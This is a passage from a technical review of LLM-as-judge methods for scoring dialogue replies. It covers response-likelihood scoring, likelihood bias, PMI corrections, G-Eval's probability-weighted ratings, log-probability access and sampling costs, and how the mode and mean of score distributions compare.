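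One possible explanation is that tuning changed how the model begins an answer. The prompt offers "(a) Yes." as an option, but GPTScore measures the probability of the bare word "Yes". A model that has learned to repeat the option's letter, or to open with a full sentence, gives "Yes" a low probability even when it would judge the dialogue favourably, so the score depends partly on answer format. Comparing "Yes" with "No", as Zhang and colleagues did, removes much of this effect. Nobody appears to have rerun the GPT-3 experiment that way, so this remains a guess.

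The wording of the question can also change the results substantially, even with the same model. When Fu and colleagues asked text-curie-001 whether a response was interesting, its answers correlated at 0.308 with the human ratings of interest. When they asked whether it was "an interesting response that is specific and engaging", the correlation rose to 0.486. Adding more criteria raised it to 0.514, slightly above the result for the much larger text-davinci-001 with the plain question. Because a few words can make this much difference, it is risky to rank judge models using one prompt. The gain also suggests that the human ratings of interest reflect a good deal of general approval.

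### Are better replies more probable?

The premise of response-likelihood scoring is plausible for translation and summaries, where the source text strongly limits what a good output can contain. It is weaker for conversation, where many different replies to the same context can be good (the one-to-many problem). If a context allows a thousand equally good replies, their average probability can be at most 0.001, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. "I don't know" fits many contexts and may well be more probable than any of those replies. A joke or an unexpected piece of information is improbable almost by definition, but it may be what makes a reply interesting.

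The BARTScore results from the same comparison are a better test of the premise than GPTScore's, because BARTScore really does score the text under evaluation. One version had received further training on news summaries and paraphrases. Its correlations on FED's single replies were:

| Criterion | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.284 |
| Semantically appropriate | 0.261 |
| Relevant | 0.194 |
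| Correct | 0.124 |
| Understandable | 0.045 |
| Engaging | −0.025 |
| Interesting | −0.101 |
| Specific | −0.162 |

We would expect this pattern if probable replies are well formed but dull, though the evidence is thin. All the correlations are low, and with 100 items, none of the negative ones is clearly different from zero. BARTScore without the further training doesn't show the pattern, with 0.159 for interesting and 0.140 for fluent. A model trained to summarise and paraphrase presumably assigns high probability to replies that restate the context, and replies that only restate it are seldom interesting. A model trained on conversation might behave differently.

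Likelihood can also affect scores that are supposed to be independent of it. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call likelihood bias, where a judge model overrates probable texts and underrates improbable ones compared with human raters. Two sentences with the same meaning can differ in probability just because of their word order. The judge models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, gave probability-weighted ratings to sentences written from structured data and to corrections of ungrammatical sentences, not to dialogue.

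To measure the bias, Ohi and colleagues rescaled the human and model ratings to a common mean and range, then subtracted the human rating from the model's. They correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A correlation of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model's errors follow likelihood perfectly.

| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data, all criteria | 0.38 | 0.17 |
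| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Corrected sentences, all criteria | 0.43 | 0.21 |

On the sentences from data, the bias was weaker for fluency than for relevance. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood does less harm to fluency scores because it is closely related to fluency. Relevance depends on whether the text matches its input, and a fluent sentence may not match it.

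The figures are less certain for two reasons. GPT-3.5 didn't report the probability of a given text, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's probabilities for both judges. They also used the log-probability of the whole text rather than the average per token. Longer texts therefore count as less likely, and a judge that simply overrated short texts would appear to have likelihood bias.

Ohi and colleagues reduced the bias by putting eight of the most biased examples into the prompt, each with its human rating. The baseline prompts also contained eight examples, but these were chosen at random. For sentences generated from data, the change lowered Llama's overall bias from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

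In response-likelihood scoring, the likelihood of a reply is the whole score. It depends on the judge model, which may assign a higher probability, and therefore a higher score, to replies in its own style. Because the score contains no separate judgment, a correction for likelihood bias has to change the formula.

### Pointwise mutual information

The usual correction is to subtract the probability that the reply would have without the context:

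PMI(context, reply) = log p(reply | context) − log p(reply)

This difference is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two texts. It measures how much the context raises the probability of the reply. Suppose "I don't know" has a log-probability of −4 after a question about films and −5 with no context, so its PMI is 1. A reply about the new Turing film has a log-probability of −14 with the context and −22 without it, so its PMI is 8. PMI therefore ranks the specific reply above "I don't know", even though the specific reply has the lower likelihood.

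The correction has its own drawbacks. A reply that copies the previous message would usually get a very high PMI, because the context makes its words much more probable. The correction also partly removes the penalty for a clumsy sentence, which is improbable with or without the context, so the two values partly cancel.

Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, applied the idea to FED rather than to GPTScore. Their measure involves three texts: the conversation so far, the reply, and one of FED's follow-up remarks. With LL for the average log-probability per token of a sequence, it is:

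C-PMI = LL(history, reply, remark) + LL(remark) − LL(history, remark) − LL(reply, remark)

A large value means that the history and the reply are still closely related once the remark is given. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the interaction between them didn't prompt the remark. A low value for a positive remark therefore counts in the reply's favour. They put the measure in the place of FED's negative log-likelihood and kept everything else, including DialoGPT. The Spearman correlations for single replies, with FED rerun on the same data, were:

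| Criterion | FED | FED with C-PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.325 | 0.482 |
| Engaging | 0.176 | 0.370 |
| Specific | 0.230 | 0.287 |
| Semantically appropriate | 0.077 | 0.181 |
| Correct | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Fluent | 0.015 | 0.176 |
| Relevant | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Understandable | 0.060 | 0.111 |
| Average | 0.147 | 0.239 |

The gain is real, but it only partly fits the theory. A measure of the connection between a reply and its context should help most with relevance, but relevance is the only criterion that didn't improve. The formula is also only loosely a mutual information. Adding and subtracting the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of a ratio of those probabilities, but not after each logarithm has been divided by a different number of tokens.

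Part of C-PMI's improvement may come from fixing a fault in FED's scorer, which it replaced. Mehri and Eskenazi describe FED's score as the likelihood of the remark alone, but according to Ren and colleagues, the scorer averages over the whole sequence of context, reply and remark. If so, a long context dilutes the effect of the remark. If a criterion also has more negative than positive remarks, the likelihood of the context and reply doesn't cancel out, which raises the scores of improbable replies. C-PMI subtracts some of this unwanted likelihood, but takes about twice as long to compute as FED's score.

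### Response likelihood in current tools

*PMIScore* (2026) continues work on the corrected form with an unsupervised measure of how engaging a dialogue is, also based on pointwise mutual information. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still recommends the plain form, GPTScore, for uses that include assessing the engagement and coherence of dialogue replies. The evidence for that use is the FED experiment, but a developer who scores the replies' own tokens would be using a method that the experiment didn't test.

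Many interfaces return log-probabilities only for tokens that the model writes. G-Eval needs only those, but response-likelihood scoring needs log-probabilities for text that the user supplies. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the evaluation software Inspect, describes a scorer that uses the log-probabilities of the last part of a supplied text. It works only through vLLM, a program for running open models, either directly or behind Amazon's SageMaker service. The software library CAPPr also scores supplied completions, but the only OpenAI models it works with are some of those on the older completions interface. A team that wants to score replies this way will usually have to run an open model.

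## G-Eval: averaging the possible ratings by their probabilities

G-Eval asks the judge model for a rating, as direct scoring does, but then averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. The reply's own likelihood isn't part of the formula, although Ohi and colleagues found that it can still influence ratings of this kind.

### The prompt and the formula

Liu and colleagues build a score in this order:

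1. The developer describes the task and defines one criterion with its scale.
2. The judge model reads this description and writes evaluation steps, which are general instructions for judging the criterion. It does so once, and every later prompt contains the same steps.
3. A program adds the conversation and the reply, and ends the prompt with a form in which only the rating is missing.
4. The program reads the probability of each possible rating and computes the average.

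The engagingness prompt for Topical-Chat shows how this looks in practice. Its opening explains that the model will receive a conversation between two people, one possible next response, and the interesting fact that the response concerns. Then comes the criterion, phrased as "Is the response dull/interesting?", with a description of each level:

| Rating | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dull | Generic and dull |
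| 2 | Somewhat interesting | Could engage the other speaker, for example with an opinion or a thought |
| 3 | Interesting | Very interesting, or presents an interesting fact |

The evaluation steps are to read the conversation, the fact and the response, rate the response from 1 to 3 on the criterion, and briefly explain the rating. The prompt then gives those three texts and ends with the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the line "- Engagingness:", so the most natural next token is a digit.

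The score is the sum, over all ratings s on the scale, of each rating times its probability:

score = Σ p(s) · s

Suppose the judge model gives the reply about the Turing film probabilities of 0.05 for a rating of 1, 0.60 for a 2 and 0.35 for a 3. Its G-Eval score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 2.30. A duller reply with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for the same ratings scores 1.80. Direct scoring with greedy decoding would give both replies a 2.

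Liu and colleagues call the evaluation steps a chain of thought, which is a little misleading. The model writes the steps before it has seen any reply, so they can't contain an analysis of a particular reply, as written reasoning would. In the engagingness prompt, the steps add almost nothing to the criterion, since they only tell the model to read, rate and explain. The instruction to explain contradicts the form, which allows only scores. This probably does little harm, because an explanation written after the score can't change it.

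The steps for summary coherence are more specific. The model has to identify the article's main topic and key points, and check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order. On SummEval, including evaluation steps raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation from 0.500 to 0.514. Most of the gain came from fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.455, while the other three criteria gained between 0.009 and 0.018. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat this test on dialogue, and they also tested G-Eval without probabilities only on SummEval.

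Developers should proofread model-written steps, because a mistake in them affects every rating. In the paper's overview figure, the steps for rating coherence give the scale as 1 to 10 but then list 5 as the highest score. The full prompt in the appendix has the correct scale of 1 to 5.

### Results on Topical-Chat

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval with two judge models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and GPT-4. These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings on Topical-Chat, with the average Pearson correlation in the last column. USR is the evaluator that Mehri and Eskenazi released with the dataset. UniEval is built on T5, a smaller language model that UniEval's developers trained to answer questions about a text's quality.

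| Evaluator | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average | Average (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.191 | 0.302 | 0.439 | 0.391 | 0.331 | 0.290 |
| USR | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.403 | 0.358 |
| UniEval | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 | 0.552 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.574 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 | 0.575 |

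G-Eval has the highest average with either judge model, but its lead over UniEval may be much smaller than it looks. With GPT-4 as the judge, it leads by 0.171 in average Spearman correlation but by only 0.023 in average Pearson correlation. UniEval has the higher Pearson correlation on coherence (0.602 against 0.594) and groundedness (0.577 against 0.531).

UniEval's numbers also look odd, because its Spearman correlation is only 73% to 79% of its Pearson correlation on each of the four criteria. No other evaluator in the table shows this pattern. A Kendall correlation is typically lower than the Spearman correlation on the same data by about that much. On SummEval, for example, UniEval averages 0.377 for Kendall and 0.474 for Spearman. The caption of the Topical-Chat table lists Spearman and Kendall, but the column headings are the symbols for Pearson and Spearman. So the 0.417 may be a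 Kendall correlation. UniEval's Spearman correlation would then be 0.552, and G-Eval's lead would shrink to 0.036. This is a guess from the pattern of the numbers, but it is a good reason to check the larger gap before quoting it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are practically equal as judges on Topical-Chat, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is relatively easy for G-Eval. GPT-4 was clearly better on QAGS, a test of factual consistency in summaries, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.611 against 0.461 for GPT-3.5. Disagreement among the human raters also limits how high any judge model can score on Topical-Chat, and much of the correlation there may come from telling human replies from those of the small model.

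The high figures for engagingness may partly reflect how it is defined. A reply that presents an interesting fact can earn a 3, and on Topical-Chat the speaker has just received such a fact. Even METEOR, which only compares words with a reference reply, reaches 0.439 on engagingness but 0.191 on naturalness, probably because a reply that uses the fact shares words with a reference that also uses it.

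The Topical-Chat table doesn't include GPTScore, so it can't show whether G-Eval is the better method for dialogue. Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore's dialogue prompts on FED, which Liu and colleagues didn't use. Both papers report SummEval results for text-davinci-003, where GPTScore averaged 0.417 and G-Eval 0.401. G-Eval was ahead on three criteria by at most 0.021 and behind on consistency by 0.063. G-Eval took a clear lead on summaries only with GPT-4, averaging 0.514, but GPT-4 also rated GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones even when people preferred the human ones.

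### Weighted ratings before G-Eval

Huynh and colleagues averaged ratings by probability in January 2023, about two months before G-Eval appeared, in a paper mainly about dialogue. Their FED prompt gives a one-sentence task, such as rating how interesting the response is given the dialogue history, followed by three example dialogues with their human ratings and then the new item, with no evaluation steps.

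Their score uses only the three most probable ratings and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Most FED criteria have three levels, so no rating is left out. The overall rating has five levels, so dropping two can change the score. Suppose the ratings 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.02, 0.06, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.12. The full average is 3.74. The three most probable ratings are 3, 4 and 5, and their rescaled average is 3.91. When a reply is good, the dropped ratings are often the low ones.

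These are the Spearman correlations for overall quality on FED, with example dialogues that Huynh and colleagues picked by hand. The first row is the FED metric, which measures the likelihood of follow-up remarks.

| Judge model | Parameters | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED metric (DialoGPT) | 762 million | 0.209 | 0.443 |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 0.274 | 0.531 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 0.433 | 0.530 |
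| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 0.445 | 0.585 |
| TNLGv2 | 530 billion | 0.475 | 0.688 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 0.536 | 0.690 |

Training mattered more than size for rating single replies. Flan-T5, which was trained to follow instructions on many tasks, including dialogue, came within 0.03 of a model more than 170 times larger.

The choice of example dialogues mattered even more. For single replies, TNLGv2 reached 0.475 with hand-picked examples, 0.380 with random ones, and 0.514 with examples that a search algorithm chose for their similarity to the new item. For whole dialogues, it reached 0.688 with hand-picked examples, 0.570 with random ones, and 0.531 with similar ones. Huynh and colleagues had picked examples that covered a wide range of ratings. Similar dialogues may all have similar ratings, and so show the judge model little about how to use the rest of the scale.

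### The yes/no version

For a second experiment, Huynh and colleagues replaced the scale with a question: "Is the above response a good response to the conversation?" The score is

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Dividing by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities removes the effect of the probability that the model gives to all other words. If "yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.02, the score is 0.75, even though the model would begin with another word 92% of the time. GPTScore omits this step for its dialogue prompts. In log-probabilities, the same formula is 1 / (1 + e^(log p(no) − log p(yes))), which depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

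The table shows Spearman correlations for overall quality, except on DailyDialog, where they are for appropriateness. Each prompt contained four examples with similar contexts. The last column shows the best of six earlier evaluators.

| Dataset | InstructGPT | Flan-T5 | TNLGv2 | Best earlier evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat (USR) | 0.616 | 0.447 | 0.129 | 0.319 |
| PersonaChat (USR) | 0.687 | 0.578 | 0.339 | 0.493 |
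| DailyDialog (Zhao) | 0.716 | 0.657 | 0.424 | 0.532 |
| FED, single replies | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.172 | 0.247 |
| FED, whole dialogues | 0.412 | 0.492 | 0.549 | 0.555 |

A two-point question can evidently rank single replies well. InstructGPT reached 0.506 on FED with it, close to its 0.536 with weighted ratings. On whole dialogues, its result fell from 0.690 with weighted ratings to 0.412 with the two-point question. One likely reason is that the question concerns a single response, while the human raters judged the whole conversation. The two experiments also used different examples, so they don't isolate the effect of the scale.

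The yes/no score is still in use. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own answers to mathematics problems. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. Across six combinations of model and problem set, the result was 0.52 to 0.70 using the written verdict alone and 0.70 to 0.87 using the probability. The gain may differ for dialogue, where the judge's question has no answer as clear as whether a mathematical solution is correct.

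Between 68% and 96% of these scores lay within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Their order was still informative, so a program shouldn't round yes/no scores to two decimals before ranking replies.

### From log-probabilities to a score

Suppose an interface returns log-probabilities of −0.36 for the token 4, −1.39 for 3 and −3.00 for 5. Raising e to each value gives the probabilities.

| Rating | Log-probability | Probability | Renormalised weight | Rating × weight |
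|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.39 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 4 | −0.36 | 0.698 | 0.700 | 2.800 |
| 5 | −3.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Total | | 0.997 | 1.000 | 3.80 |

In the middle step, renormalisation, the program divides each of the three probabilities by their sum, which is 0.997 because the model assigns the rest to other tokens. This barely changes the average here, which would be 3.79 without it.

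Renormalisation matters more when the missing share of probability is large. If the model gives 4 and 5 a probability of 0.45 each, and the remaining 0.10 goes to words such as "The", the plain sum is 4.05 and the renormalised score is 4.50. G-Eval's published formula doesn't include renormalisation, so applying it to an incomplete set of probabilities would lower a reply's score simply because the model gave digits less probability.

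Renormalisation can also hide a failure. If the ratings' probabilities sum to only 0.02, the model would most likely have written something else, perhaps a refusal or an introductory sentence, yet the renormalised score will look as precise as any other. A program should record the sum before dividing by it, and treat items with a low sum as invalid.

The formula that Huynh and colleagues print uses the log-probabilities themselves, without converting them to probabilities. Here it would give the rating 5 a weight of 0.63 and raise the score from 3.80 to 4.34.

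Their yes/no results suggest that their program did not do this. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the correct score is 0.80, but the literal formula gives 0.12. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the correct score is 0.40 and the literal formula gives 0.64. Whenever the two words share nearly all the probability, the literal formula ranks the replies in reverse order, so a good judge model would get strongly negative correlations. InstructGPT's correlations were positive on all eight datasets. The published formula is therefore most likely careless notation, but code that followed it literally would produce wrong scores.

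### Reading the probabilities from a model

A developer who runs an open model can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. The model only has to process the prompt once, without generating any text.

The program must read the probabilities at the position where the judge model writes the rating. G-Eval's form suited text-davinci-003, which continued the text it received. A chat model starts a new message, and Thelwall and Yang (2025) warn in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* that it may begin with a comment. If the judge model writes "Engagingness: 2", the probabilities of the possible ratings are at the position of the 2. In JSON output, they are even further along.

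One rating can also correspond to several tokens. Many vocabularies contain both "4" and "4" with a space before it, and some models may write "four". The program should add up the probabilities of all the forms that express the same rating, but a loose matching rule also counts unrelated words. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens that a simple rule counted as beginning with "no", including "not" and "November". The extra tokens hardly changed their results, because they rarely had much probability at the position where the model gives its verdict.

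Commercial interfaces usually return only a short list of the most probable tokens, with a typical limit of 20 according to Gulati and Wunder. That limit made almost no difference for their yes/no score. Both "yes" and "no" were missing from the list for at most 7 of 4,883 answers, and the measure of ranking quality changed by less than 0.0001.

A short list is usually enough for a scale of 1 to 5 as well, and a program can check this because a token missing from the list can't be more probable than the last token on it. If two ratings are missing and the last listed token has a probability of 0.001, the missing ratings have a combined probability of at most 0.002 and can change the score by no more than about 0.008. On a scale of 0 to 100, a list of 20 tokens holds at most 20 of the 101 possible ratings, and the combined probability of the missing ones can be large.

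Ratings of more than one token cause a larger error. Some models split 10 into "1" and "0". Suppose such a model is rating a reply from 1 to 10 and assigns first-token probabilities of 0.4 to "9", 0.2 to "8" and 0.4 to "1", where the "1" is almost always the start of a 10. The correct average is about 9.2, but a program that treats the "1" as a rating of 1 computes 5.6.

To separate a rating of 1 from a rating of 10, the program has to multiply the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" comes after it. If the model wrote 9, an interface that lists alternatives only along the text the model wrote doesn't provide the probability of "0" after "1". Decimal ratings such as 4.5 have the same problem, because they usually take three tokens. The simplest solution is a scale on which every rating is a single digit.

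### Which current models provide probabilities

Access to log-probabilities varies from one commercial model to the next, and models that reason before answering often don't provide them. OpenAI has an option in its Responses interface that adds log-probabilities to the output. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, the company instructs them to remove this option unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Only some of the models allow that setting:

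| OpenAI model | Can developers turn reasoning off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log probabilities or a custom temperature. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, doesn't mention log probabilities. The guide implies, but doesn't explicitly state, that log probabilities are available for the three models that allow "none", so a short test request is worthwhile before building an evaluation that relies on them.

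Developers have found that the option can fail even on models that accept it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, they tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned a list of five tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the token they had written, but gave a server error when developers requested two or more alternatives. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

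G-Eval needs the probability of each possible rating, not just the one the model writes. If the model writes a 4 that has a probability of 0.70, the average could be as low as 3.1 if the remaining 0.30 all belongs to 1, or as high as 4.3 if it all belongs to 5.

Some older models without built-in reasoning give full lists of the most probable tokens. In another forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posted a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. Thelwall and Yang reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini did not provide token probabilities.

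Like Liu and colleagues with GPT-4 in 2023, anyone who wants to use GPT-6 Astra as a judge therefore has to choose between using a weaker model that provides probabilities and estimating the stronger model's probabilities from repeated ratings. Reasoning before the rating also changes the score distribution, so the two options may differ in more than precision.

### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

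Liu and colleagues estimated each rating's probability by sampling 20 GPT-4 ratings per item, with the temperature at 1 and no restriction on which tokens the model could draw. At a lower temperature, the model would give the most probable rating more often than its probability warrants, which would pull the average toward that rating. Models with a fixed temperature of 1 suit this method well.

The average of a limited number of draws contains random error. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of draws. If the ratings for a reply have a standard deviation of 0.7, then 20 draws give

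0.7 / √20 ≈ 0.16

So the estimate will often differ by 0.1 or 0.2 from the average that the exact probabilities would give. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, or 80 instead of 20.

A comparison of two replies combines the errors in both averages, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.22. If the true averages differ by 0.2, the sampled averages put the replies in the wrong order nearly one time in five. Sampling also often misses unlikely ratings. For example, a rating with a probability of 3% fails to appear in 20 draws more than half the time.

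This sampling error harms an evaluation more when the replies are similar in quality. If the replies' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 across the dataset, as they might when good human replies appear alongside poor ones from a small model, the error lowers a Pearson correlation with human ratings by only about 2%. If all the replies come from similar chatbots and the standard deviation is 0.2, the correlation falls by about 21%. Twenty draws may therefore be enough for Topical-Chat but too few for choosing between two versions of the same system.

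Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o-mini for the probabilities directly, using 96,800 journal articles from a British research assessment with a scale of one to four stars. The model gave a table with the percentage likelihood of each score, from which they computed a weighted average. The experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang used each department's average as the quality indicator. The methods can still be usefully compared, because the indicator was the same for all of them. The averages from the tables correlated substantially less well with it than ordinary ratings did. Averages based on token probabilities correlated slightly better than the written scores, and cost less than comparable repeated ratings.

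The price of sampling depends mainly on the text that the model writes. Consider four criteria for each of Topical-Chat's 360 replies, which makes 1,440 ratings, and assume a prompt of 1,000 tokens. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the model writes 300 tokens per rating, nearly all of them reasoning, the approximate costs are:

| Judge model and method | Cost of 1,440 scores |
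|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one rating each | $7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 20 ratings each | $144 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 20 ratings each, with the prompt cached | $93 |
| GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, token probabilities | $0.15 |

With caching, OpenAI stores the processed prompt and charges much less to reuse it, here $0.10 per million tokens instead of the initial $2.50. Caching reduces the cost of sampling by only about a third, because the model still writes new reasoning for each rating. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and needs to write only a few tokens per rating.

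A developer can use a small set of human ratings to test whether the stronger model is worth several hundred times the price. On Topical-Chat in 2023, it would not have been worth it, because GPT-3.5 with token probabilities did as well as GPT-4 with 20 sampled ratings.

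## Single rating or average: ties, scales and correlation measures

### What the mode and the mean discard

Direct scoring with greedy decoding gives the mode of the score distribution, and G-Eval gives the mean. Two replies can have the same mode but different means. For instance, if the probabilities of ratings 2, 3 and 4 are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 for one reply and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 for another, both replies have a mode of 3, but their means are 3.35 and 2.80.

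The mode and the mean can also rank replies in opposite orders. A reply with probabilities of 0.55 for a 4 and 0.45 for a 2 has a mode of 4 and a mean of 3.10. A reply with 0.60 for a 3 and 0.40 for a 4 has a lower mode, 3, but a higher mean, 3.40.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that keeping only the most probable rating loses information. Their proof uses two distributions with different values of ε, each giving rating m a probability of 1 − ε and rating a a probability of ε. The mean, m + ε(a − m), changes with ε, but the mode stays at m as long as ε is below 0.5. With m = 4 and a = 3, ε values of 0.1 and 0.4 give means of 3.9 and 3.6.

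The theorem is correct, but it shows only that the mean separates some distributions that the mode can't, not that it separates all of them. It doesn't involve human ratings, so it doesn't establish whether a reply with a mean of 3.9 is better than one with a mean of 3.6.

The mean discards information too. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) give the example of two replies rated on a scale of 1 to 3. One has a probability of 0.5 for a 1 and 0.5 for a 3, and the other is certain to get a 2, but both have a mean of 2. Their method combines the whole score distributions of six small open models. They also trained versions of it on less information. The Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over ten combinations of dataset and scale, was 0.263 with modes only, 0.310 with means only, and 0.367 with both, so the mode added useful information that the mean lacked.

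The width of the score distribution also gives a little information about how much human raters disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on 1,000 chatbot responses. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution correlated with that of the human ratings at 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence. There was no correlation for complexity or verbosity. A developer who wants to find replies that people may disagree about could store the standard deviation along with the mean, though it is a weak signal.

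### Which error each statistic minimises

The best single number to report depends on how we count errors. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, give the example of a model that predicts how many stars a customer gave a keyboard. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. If these probabilities are right, the expected errors are:

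| Prediction | Chance of not matching exactly | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 5 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| Median, 3 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Mean, 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

The mode is best for exact matches, the median for absolute error and the mean for squared error. The result for the mean follows from a short formula. For any prediction a, the expected squared error is

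variance + (mean − a)²

The variance here is 2.76, which is the lowest expected squared error any prediction can achieve. Predicting the mode, 5, instead of the mean, 3.2, adds (3.2 − 5)² = 3.24, for a total of 6.00. For absolute error, raising the prediction slightly brings it closer to all the higher ratings and further from all the lower ones. This reduces the expected error until half the probability lies on each side, at the median.

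Greedy decoding is a sensible choice for counting how often a judge model picks the same rubric level as a person, as Rao and Callison-Burch did. For ranking, Lukasik and colleagues cite a proof that the mean is optimal when the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order equals the difference between their true ratings.

Lukasik and colleagues call the general approach regression-aware inference, which means choosing an error measure and then computing the statistic that minimises it. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models, mostly by drawing 16 answers per item. The two tasks were rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5 and predicting the star rating of Amazon reviews.

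| Task and measure | Model size | Greedy decoding | Mean or median of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, root mean squared error (mean) | Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 |
| | Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 |
| Sentence similarity, ranking quality (mean) | Smallest | 0.797 | 0.889 |
| | Largest | 0.905 | 0.961 |
| Amazon reviews, mean absolute error (median) | Smallest | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| | Largest | 0.294 | 0.291 |

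Lower is better for the two error measures, and higher is better for ranking quality. The reductions in error shrank as the models grew, and on the reviews they almost disappeared. Larger models concentrated their probability on fewer ratings, which brings the mode, median and mean closer together. The gain in ranking quality remained substantial even for the largest model, and most comparisons of dialogue evaluators measure ranking.

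A probability-weighted average can be less accurate than a single rating. Lukasik and colleagues averaged 11 evenly spaced similarity values, weighted by the probabilities FLAN-T5 XL gave them, and got an error of 0.741, compared with 0.713 from greedy decoding. Averaging sampled answers from the same model reduced the error to 0.676. They suggest that sampling finds the values the model considers most probable, which may lie between the 11 fixed ones.

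All these rules assume that the model's probabilities match how often people would give each rating, which may not be true. Lukasik and colleagues found it useful to sharpen the distributions before averaging. *TRACT* (2025) warns that averaging can still leave large errors if developers fine-tuned the model with the usual training objective, which treats a prediction of 1 as no worse than a prediction of 4 when the right answer is 5. As a remedy, it describes training the model directly on the squared error of its average. *RELISH* (2026) adds that regression-aware inference takes more computation than ordinary decoding.

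The probabilities can be less accurate for ranking replies than for predicting their ratings. If a judge model's mean ratings are all exactly one point too low, its squared error is large but its ranking of the replies is unaffected.

### G-Eval's test without probabilities

The evidence for weighting in *G-EVAL* comes from SummEval, the set of rated news summaries, so it doesn't cover dialogue. Liu and colleagues scored the summaries with and without probabilities and reported these average correlations with human ratings:

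| Judge model | Score | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Without probabilities | 0.346 | 0.317 |
| GPT-3.5 | With probabilities | 0.401 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | Without probabilities | 0.502 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4 | With probabilities | 0.514 | 0.418 |

With GPT-4, weighting raised the Spearman correlation but lowered the Kendall correlation on all four criteria. The published averages for the weighted scores are slightly too low. The correlations for the four criteria average 0.523 for Spearman and 0.423 for Kendall, so weighting raised the Spearman average by about 0.020 rather than 0.012, and it still lowered the Kendall average.

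Written ratings produce many tied pairs, which count neither as agreement nor as disagreement with the human order. Liu and colleagues argue that these ties can inflate the Kendall correlation, and that the Spearman correlation shows the benefit of weighting ratings by probability.

Whether they are right depends on which version of Kendall correlation they used, which the paper doesn't state. Let C be the number of pairs that the judge model and the human raters put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and N the number of all pairs. T is the number of pairs tied in the judge model's scores, and U the number tied in the human ratings. The two common versions are:

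tau-a = (C − D) / N

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T)(N − U))

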